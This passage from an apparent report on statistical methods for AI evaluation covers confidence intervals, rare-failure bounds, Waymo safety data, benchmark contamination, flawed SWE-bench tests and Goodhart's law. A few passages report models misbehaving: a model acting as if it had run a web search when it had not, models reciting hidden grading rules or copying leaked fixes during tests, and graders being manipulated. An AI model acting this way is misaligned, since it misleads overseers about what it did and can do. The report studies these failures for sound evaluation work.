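Only the relevant cases count towards a metric, and they may be a small part of the whole test. The Medicaid study had 2,000 messages, but only the 165 dangerous ones could be used to measure sensitivity. A tool that caught 132 of them would score exactly 80 per cent, but it would have to catch 141 for the lower end of its confidence interval to reach 80 per cent.

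Tasks are often not independent either. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide by a researcher at Anthropic, explains how to correct for questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions are worth fewer than ten separate ones. The corrected standard error is

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

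where s̄ is the average score and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If questions in a group tend to succeed and fail together, the sum is positive and the interval widens. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, it nearly doubled. The benchmark's 2,500 questions were worth only about 700 independent ones.

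An evaluator must also decide which tasks the score should describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on exactly the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, the rate on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual formula suits generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models may differ reliably on the benchmark even though the evidence can't show which is better on similar questions.

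A release decision usually concerns future tasks, so generalized accuracy is the right target. Benchmark accuracy would be enough for a system that only fills in the same forty forms. Keller's team also recommends a method that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. In an analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals, though it needs more assumptions. Neither kind of interval accounts for real tasks that differ from the benchmark's.

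### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Comparisons need less data when both systems attempt the same tasks, because some tasks are hard for both. If r is the correlation between the two systems' scores across tasks, the standard error of the difference between systems A and B is

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose two systems score four points apart, each with a standard error of 1.8. If the evaluator treats the results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1 to 9, and the lead may be due to chance. If the evaluator instead accounts for a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' results on the same questions, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 7.5, and the lead is probably real.

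Miller gives an invented example in which one model beats another on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points. Both leads are within the range expected from chance, but the other model's 2.5-point lead on the third benchmark is outside it. The third benchmark has 5,000 questions, while one of the others has only 164. A buyer might still choose the first model because it scored higher on two of the three.

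The number of questions needed to detect a gap of size δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω² / δ²

where ω² is the variance of the difference between the systems from question to question. The two constants give a 5 per cent risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist and an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does. With a plausible ω² of 1/9, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap. This assumes that a system would get the same score on a question every time. With one run per question and the amount of random variation that Miller assumes in another example, the formula gives about 3,900.

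Running each question several times reduces the random variation, but only up to a point. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, going from one run to ten cuts the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would cut it only to 6.6, so detecting a smaller gap takes more questions. Miller also warns against making a model's answers less random just to get steadier scores, because that changes the system under test and can make its average score less certain.

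The same intervals apply to a non-inferiority margin. Suppose a company will accept a loss of up to two points, and the new system scores half a point below the old one. If the standard error of the difference is one point, the interval runs from about −2.5 to 1.5. The new system fails, because the loss might exceed two points. With four times as many tasks, the interval shrinks to between −1.5 and 0.5, and the system passes. "No significant difference" is much weaker evidence, because a small enough test will rarely find one between any two systems.

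Margins can also add up. If each of five successive versions is two points worse than the last, all five can pass even though the final one is ten points worse than the original. A company can prevent this by comparing every version with the same fixed baseline.

### Failures too rare to count

Standard errors are little help when a test produces no failures, because the formula then gives zero. Evaluators can instead ask how high the true failure rate could be and still leave a clean record. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

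n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 trials, an evaluator therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those 30,000 raises the upper bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the evaluator would need roughly 47,000 trials in total, with only that one failure, to get back to 1 in 10,000. If the developer fixes the fault, the earlier trials are evidence only about the old version of the system.

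Grader errors matter a lot at these rates. If a grader detects only half of all failures, the upper bound doubles. A grader that wrongly reports a failure in one trial in 1,000 will produce about 30 false reports in 30,000 trials, and people will have to check them all.

Kalra and Paddock made the classic calculation of this kind. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the 32,719 traffic deaths in 2013 amounted to only 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a self-driving fleet would need to cover, at 95 per cent confidence, for three kinds of event. The headings give the human rates per 100 million miles.

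| Aim | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate below the human one, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The mileage in the last row gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, while five billion miles would give a 50 per cent chance. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than people, the fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles.

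Kalra and Paddock note that a non-inferiority test would need fewer miles. By their formula, if the cars are really 20 per cent safer and regulators would accept a death rate up to 10 per cent above the human one, the distance required falls from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion, which is still far beyond any test programme. They concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test-driving before release, and recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

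### What self-driving mileage can show now

Waymo has since driven far more miles than RAND's hypothetical fleet could have, mostly while carrying passengers. Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that by September 2026 Waymo had covered 271 million miles without a human driver, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

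A more detailed breakdown from Waymo covers 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. Crashes that injured anyone occurred 0.71 times per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers. There were 94 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, a reduction of 47, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. Even with so few crashes, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. If the human rate is right, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is roughly 82 to 99 per cent.

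The results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo had no serious crashes in three of its five cities, so its figures show a 100 per cent reduction in each. The rule of three gives a different upper bound for each city.

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
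| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 7.8 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 2.7 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Waymo's record of no serious crashes in Los Angeles is good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers there, and its clean record in Austin falls just short of being good evidence. In Atlanta, average human drivers would have had no serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove about 29 per cent of the time. The company's comparison of 1.2 expected crashes with none, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), is therefore very weak evidence on its own, although it sounds impressive.

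Deaths alone are still hard to judge. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. That distance is nearly the 275 million miles in RAND's table, but RAND's figure applies only if nobody died. Waymo's main measure of severe crashes combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 4 million miles a week that CleanTechnica reports, Waymo would need about 53 years to cover 11 billion miles. If the driving software changes during that time, the older miles become weaker evidence about the current version.

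Driving more miles also can't correct a bad comparison. Many human crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to about 73 per cent, which is still large. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where it drives, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

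An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general finding. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on the roads they use is therefore strong. But most of it comes from paid service, so a regulator could not have had it before deciding whether to allow that service.

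### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers of language models face the same difficulty, and researchers have tried to learn more from each test. Kim and colleagues estimate that plain random sampling would take about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value. They noticed that failures cluster. In one set of maths problems built from a template, 82 per cent of a model's failures occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7.

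The method used by Kim's team searches for inputs that cause failures, tests those more often, and then corrects for the extra testing. If it tests an input 100 times as often as the input would normally occur, each failure on it counts as one hundredth of a failure. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. It also distinguished between two models with failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 per cent. The method needs inputs that vary in known ways, and the team left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to study. It is much less useful for failures that nobody has seen yet.

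*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) breaks a rare event into steps. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long response, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those produces an extreme one, then the extreme response has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method searches near the prompts that reach each step, so it needs as few as 200 evaluations. The paper tests it on runaway length and repetition. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results can rank models but don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

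A developer may also want to predict behaviour that never appeared in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query which draws a safe reply today may draw a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. They estimate that probability, p, for each test query and convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that score above a threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to estimate the score of the riskiest query in a much larger set. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. They assume that future queries come from the same source as the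 test queries, which is not true when attackers learn from failed attempts or people use the model in new ways.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecast a new model's misbehavior and checked the forecasts against real use. OpenAI took conversations that users had with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

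The simulation was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. But its estimates of the rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation also assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Such a failure has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

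These methods are useful for finding faults and comparing models, but none can yet replace the rule of three when a pass mark requires proof that a severe failure is rare. *PosteriorBench* (2026), which compares ways of generating examples of rare behaviour, found that no earlier training method beat a baseline that first samples repeatedly to collect real examples. For catastrophic misuse, developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, which don't require an estimate of how often the harm would occur.

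### Many gates at once

Release decisions usually involve several checks, and every extra check is another chance to stop a good system by accident. If each of twenty independent checks has a 5 per cent chance of failing a sound system, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent

The 500-task test described earlier fails a good system one time in seven, so twenty such checks would stop a good system about 95 per cent of the time. Real checks often overlap, which lowers that figure. If all twenty always failed together, it would be only 5 per cent.

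A team can keep the overall risk near 5 per cent by cutting the risk at each check to 0.25 per cent. But if it only makes each check more lenient, more bad systems will pass. Keeping the same 80 per cent chance of catching a bad system requires a little over twice as many tasks per check.

Alternatively, the team can repeat any failed check on fresh tasks and block the release only if the system fails again. A sound system then has a 0.25 per cent chance of failing each check twice, which also brings its overall chance of being blocked to about 5 per cent. But a bad system with a 90 per cent chance of failing a check once has only an 81 per cent chance of failing it twice. A team might reasonably accept this greater risk of missing a bad system when checking for slow responses or clumsy wording, but not when checking for missed emergencies.

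Retrying until the system passes is much riskier. An unsafe system with a 5 per cent chance of passing a check by luck has a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The chance of an error grows in the same way when a company repeats checks after release.

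## Faulty tasks, leaked answers and tests that miss what they name

More trials reduce the effect of chance, but they don't fix tasks that measure the wrong thing or a grader that rejects correct answers. These are failures of construct validity, and many benchmark makers do little to check for them.

### How benchmark makers define and sample

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences for papers on language-model benchmarks. They narrowed 2,189 candidates to 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each paper defined the concept it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

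Most of the papers (78 per cent) defined the construct, but almost half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness. About 12 per cent took all their tasks from data that was easy to obtain, and only 17 per cent picked any tasks at random from a defined range. Results from convenient data can be misleading. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model can do well on it and still go wrong with larger numbers.

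Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell whether a model's lead was due to chance. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are very influential.

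Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define what they intend to measure, stop unrelated skills (such as following an output format) from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole range of what is being measured. Benchmark makers should also state the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, report uncertainty, study models' errors, and explain why the score supports the claim.

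### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a test

SWE-bench, a family of programming benchmarks, shows that a plausible design can have many flaws. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report a bug or request a feature by opening an "issue", and a developer with a solution submits it as a "pull request", often with new tests.

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests and kept only tasks where at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it, which left 2,294 tasks.

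The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The grader runs tests that the model can't see. Tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it check that the patch solves the problem, while tests that passed both times check that it hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks.

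The tests make grading easy and repeatable, but the projects' developers wrote each one to check a particular fix, sometimes after a discussion that the model is not shown. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning in the exact words they had agreed on, so a model that made the setting work would fail.

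OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to remove tasks like this one. Each of 1,699 tasks was rated independently by three developers, who scored from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. If any of the three gave a 2 or 3, or reported another major problem, OpenAI dropped the task. This removed 68.3 per cent, and OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

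GPT-4o scored 16 per cent on the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were causing this, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

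The 59.4 per cent figure amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full 500. It doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately sampled tasks that a model had struggled with. The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Those can't have been impossible, since o3 solved them consistently, but some of their tests may have been too easy to pass.

About 49 of the flawed tasks had tests that were too narrow because they required the solution to be written in a particular way. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, and involves adding missing type information to its diagrams. The original fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name. That name isn't in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test can run.

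Another 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, checking for behaviour that the description left out. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three problems in one function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem they were given and failed the tests for the other two.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, later checked all 500 tasks in Verified. They had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, compare each description with its tests and flag tasks where a reasonable correct patch could fail. On tasks that people had already assessed, the models caught 89 per cent of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sound ones. They flagged 117 Verified tasks, or 23 per cent, and correcting for their error rates barely changes that estimate. OpenAI's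 figure of 82 therefore probably undercounts the flawed tasks in the whole benchmark.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the test requirements that the task descriptions left open, and re-graded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 systems. Of these, 61 per cent passed. Any looser test will let more patches through, so as a comparison they also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, where only 29 per cent of failed patches passed. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 6.6 to 12 points to each system's score, but some of those patches are probably wrong.

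### How researchers detect leaked answers

The issues, fixes and tests behind SWE-bench are all public, so developers can easily train on them by accident. Even a little exposure may matter. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers added copies of a mathematics test to the training data of small models, and a single copy measurably affected how well the models predicted the test's text. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and bigger models may behave differently.

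Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, so they look for signs that a model has memorized the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each Verified task for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach as it went. GPT-5 could see the original fix and the tests, so for the strongest cases another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

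Showing that a model recalls a benchmark doesn't show how much that recall raised its score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, and reordered and rewrote code without changing what the software did. Four models' scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points.

To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also applied it to tasks created after the models' release. Scores on those tasks held up, which is good evidence that familiarity had raised the scores on Verified. Some of the models' familiarity with these popular projects would also help programmers who work on them, but it would not help a company whose code is private.

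Memorisation also seems to matter more on harder tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it judged contaminated and recalculated the scores of the ten leading systems. Each score fell by more than a fifth on Verified tasks that would take a person one to four hours, and by less than a tenth on those that would take less than an hour.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found more extreme cases in base models, which have had general training on text but not the later training that turns them into assistants. After answering one test question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out others that were not in its input. It reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, including the reference solutions and a misspelling from the original.

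The study corrected for this by marking every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. But a model that has memorised a question may also be able to solve it. The published figures imply that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ERNIE got about 92 per cent of the recited questions right and about 86 per cent of the others. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, it got 97 per cent of the questions it did not recite right. It may have memorised some of those too, but the 17-point drop probably exaggerates how much ERNIE gained from the leak.

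### When a leaked fix meets a flawed test

Contamination and faulty tests distort scores more when they occur together. In one Verified task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new option named `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an option of that name at about that time, and noted that hidden tests would check for new behaviour. OpenAI had begun to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

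When a task leaves out a requirement, a model that has seen the fix can still meet it, but an equally good model that hasn't seen the fix will usually fail. Suppose 80 of 500 tasks have such requirements, and two models each solve 378 of the other 420. If the first model guesses the missing detail in 8 of the flawed tasks and the second remembers it in 40, the first scores 77 per cent and the second 84. The gap comes entirely from exposure to the answers, and adding more tasks of the same kind would only make the higher score look more trustworthy.

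Researchers have seen this outside SWE-bench. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes Schaeffer and Räuker's audit of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In 23 per cent of attempts, the model's output included grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor's output never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of those rules, the model still followed the rule.

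### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, had tried to prevent both faults. They added a list of requirements to each task and, where it mattered, the names of the functions the tests would call. To discourage training on the tasks, they chose public projects whose licences make commercial use legally difficult, and they bought private code from startups. They published 731 tasks, held back 858 from similar projects, and kept private the 276 based on the startups' code.

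In Deng and colleagues' first tests, GPT-5 solved 41.8 per cent of the public tasks but 15.7 per cent of the startup ones. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code. Contamination of the public tasks could also have contributed, and the two scores alone aren't enough to separate the explanations.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. It published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* on 8 July 2026, the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Software agents examined these repeatedly, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the 731. A separate review, in which five engineers checked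 each flagged task, found 249, or 34.1 per cent. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had not flagged, so there may be more broken ones.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories during the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

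The best model's score of 80.3 per cent means it passed 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have guessed or remembered some requirements that the tasks didn't state. It may also have passed some tasks with wrong patches because the tests were too weak to catch them.

### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak

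Strict tests lower scores by failing correct patches. Tests with low coverage check only part of what the task asks for, so they pass incomplete patches and raise scores. In the earlier formula for grader errors, s × a + f × (1 − a), strict tests reduce s, the share of right answers that pass, and low-coverage tests increase f, the share of wrong answers that pass.

The two errors can hide each other. If a system is right 70 per cent of the time, with s at 90 per cent and f at 20 per cent, its reported score is 69 per cent. This looks accurate, although the grader has failed seven correct patches in every hundred tasks and passed six wrong ones. The errors also make systems look more alike. If the grader makes the same errors with both systems, the reported gap between them is

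(s − f) × (a₁ − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are their true success rates. Systems that are right 90 and 40 per cent of the time would score 83 and 48, so a true gap of 50 points shrinks to 35.

Auditors who start from failed tasks, as OpenAI did with Verified, are unlikely to find weak tests, because weak tests let wrong solutions pass. Reviewers can also disagree about weak tests. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the agents named low coverage as the main fault in 4.1 per cent of tasks, while the engineers named it in 9.4 per cent.

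Weak tests may affect scores on Verified more than overly strict ones. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project called SWE-ABS, which wrote extra tests to catch plausible but wrong patches. These tests rejected about 20 per cent of the top 30 systems' passing patches. Those systems had solved about 75 per cent of tasks on average, so the stricter grading would lower their average score by about 15 points, whereas overly strict tests had lowered scores by at most 12. Some of the extra tests may themselves be too strict, which would make 15 points an overestimate.

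Which error does more harm depends on the decision being made. A company buying a coding assistant should worry more about weak tests, since they make a poor product look good. OpenAI used SWE-bench partly to track whether its models were becoming able to act on their own in risky ways. For that purpose, strict tests are worse because they can hide a real ability.

### Repair and saturation

Scale AI published a repaired version in October 2026, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper with Reflection AI. The team changed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Of the 480 tasks changed or discarded, 247 had faults in the grading software or its setup. Another 212 tasks, or 29 per cent of the benchmark, had unstated requirements, contradictions, descriptions that gave away the solution, or inadequate tests. That share is close to OpenAI's estimate,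 though the two teams sorted the faults differently.

The repair took 23 engineers 404 hours. If a test checked something reasonable that the description left out, they added it to the description. If the test itself was wrong, they usually discarded the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then had to solve each corrected task from the new text alone. The team also ran strong agents on every task and looked at why they failed, which exposed faults in 39 tasks that comparing the descriptions, tests and fixes had missed. Some faults only become visible when a model is good enough to write a correct solution that the tests reject.

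Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the repaired tasks, failing four, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1 per cent. A difference of two tasks can't show which model is better, so the benchmark is saturated for the leading models. Dan and colleagues also picked out 51 hard tasks, on which scores ranged from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent. These tasks separate the weaker systems well but not the top four.

The high scores don't prove that the models could do as well on new code, because the fixes were public before developers trained the models. Dan and colleagues concede that they can't rule out memorisation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination speeds up saturation, and that an ageing benchmark's remaining information comes mostly from the few tasks that are hard and uncontaminated. Like the digit test MNIST, SWE-Bench Pro V2 can still serve as a check before release.

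### What the remedies cost

Private tasks keep the answers off the web, but outsiders can't check them for faults, and good ones are expensive. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of only ten tasks, built on code licensed from companies. The best system solved 38.8 per cent over repeated attempts, but repeating the same ten tasks can't show how it would do on others. Scale AI publishes some tasks and holds back others, which allows a direct check for leaks. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public set has probably seen it.

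A model can't have memorised the fixes for tasks newer than its training data. SWE-rebench, the source of the newer tasks in Chen and colleagues' experiment, continually adds such tasks. Someone has to keep collecting them for as long as people use the benchmark, and scores from different months aren't directly comparable because the tasks have changed. Tasks from new pull requests can also have the same overly strict tests as the old ones.

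A canary string is an unusual sequence of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. Adding one takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers search for it and every copy of the files keeps it. It gives SWE-bench little protection, because the original fixes remain in public projects without the string.

OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks for testing models. New tasks don't have ready-made answers on the web, but their instructions may still be unclear. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, or 26 per cent, were underspecified, although the benchmark's creators had written the instructions from scratch and reviewed them. Long tasks also take a lot of work to write. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20, and the leading agents solved fewer than 30 per cent of them.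 With so few tasks, a score near 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

Another option is to replace the fixed tests with tests written to suit each submitted solution. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an agent writes these tests by following instructions from experts. This should reject fewer correct patches, but it makes a language model part of the grader, so the model's errors also need checking.

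Published audits would let readers judge a score for themselves. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should include an audit trail. The trail would report who reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also give a separate score for that part.

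OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard because the company published its findings but not its verdict on each task. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1 per cent on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, but nobody outside the company can check that figure.

Some checks for contamination are already routine. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the suspicious tasks out of its main scores. *SWE Atlas* also compares successful patches with the original fixes and finds little overlap, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model could remember what a fix has to do and still write it differently.

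Language models have reduced the work needed to audit benchmarks. Aggarwal and Hu's method needs only two model calls per task to find likely faults, although people still have to confirm and repair them. A published audit trail reveals a task's hidden requirements to anyone who trains a model on it, so benchmark makers may have to withhold the details until they retire the task.

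## What happens when developers optimise for a score

A benchmark with sound tasks and no leaked answers can still mislead once developers work to raise their scores on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later, broader wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

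That wording is too general to help with setting a pass mark. A score may still be useful after years of competition or become useless within weeks, depending on how it diverges from the goal.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. In the regressional variant, the proxy is a noisy measure of the goal, so choosing the highest scorers also selects for luck. A developer who tests ten versions of a model and keeps the best will usually see it score slightly lower on the next test.

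In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a grader trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The grader still gives longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

The causal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but training a model to write longer answers doesn't make them more informative.

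The adversarial variant involves another party with its own aims. If customers choose models by leaderboard rank, developers have a reason to tune for it whether or not customers benefit. A capable model may also learn to manipulate its grader. Manheim and Garrabrant relate this variant to Campbell's law, which holds that the more a number counts in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

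### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that

S = Q + N

where S is a candidate's score, Q its true quality and N noise. Q and N are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variances. If a candidate scores 2, there is no reason to credit quality with more of that than noise, so its expected quality is 1. More generally, the expected quality of a candidate that scores s is

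s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(N))

If the developer searches harder and finds a candidate that scores 4, its expected quality is 2. The gap between score and expected quality has grown from 1 to 2, but expected quality has also doubled. This kind of noise inflates scores but doesn't make selecting by score harmful.

Selection can do harm when errors are rare but very large. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur (the tail of the error distribution). They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it damages the goal.

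For example, suppose a grader measures quality exactly, except that it wrongly adds 10 points to one candidate in 1,000. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer's expected score and quality are as follows.

| Candidates tested | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
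| 10,000 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

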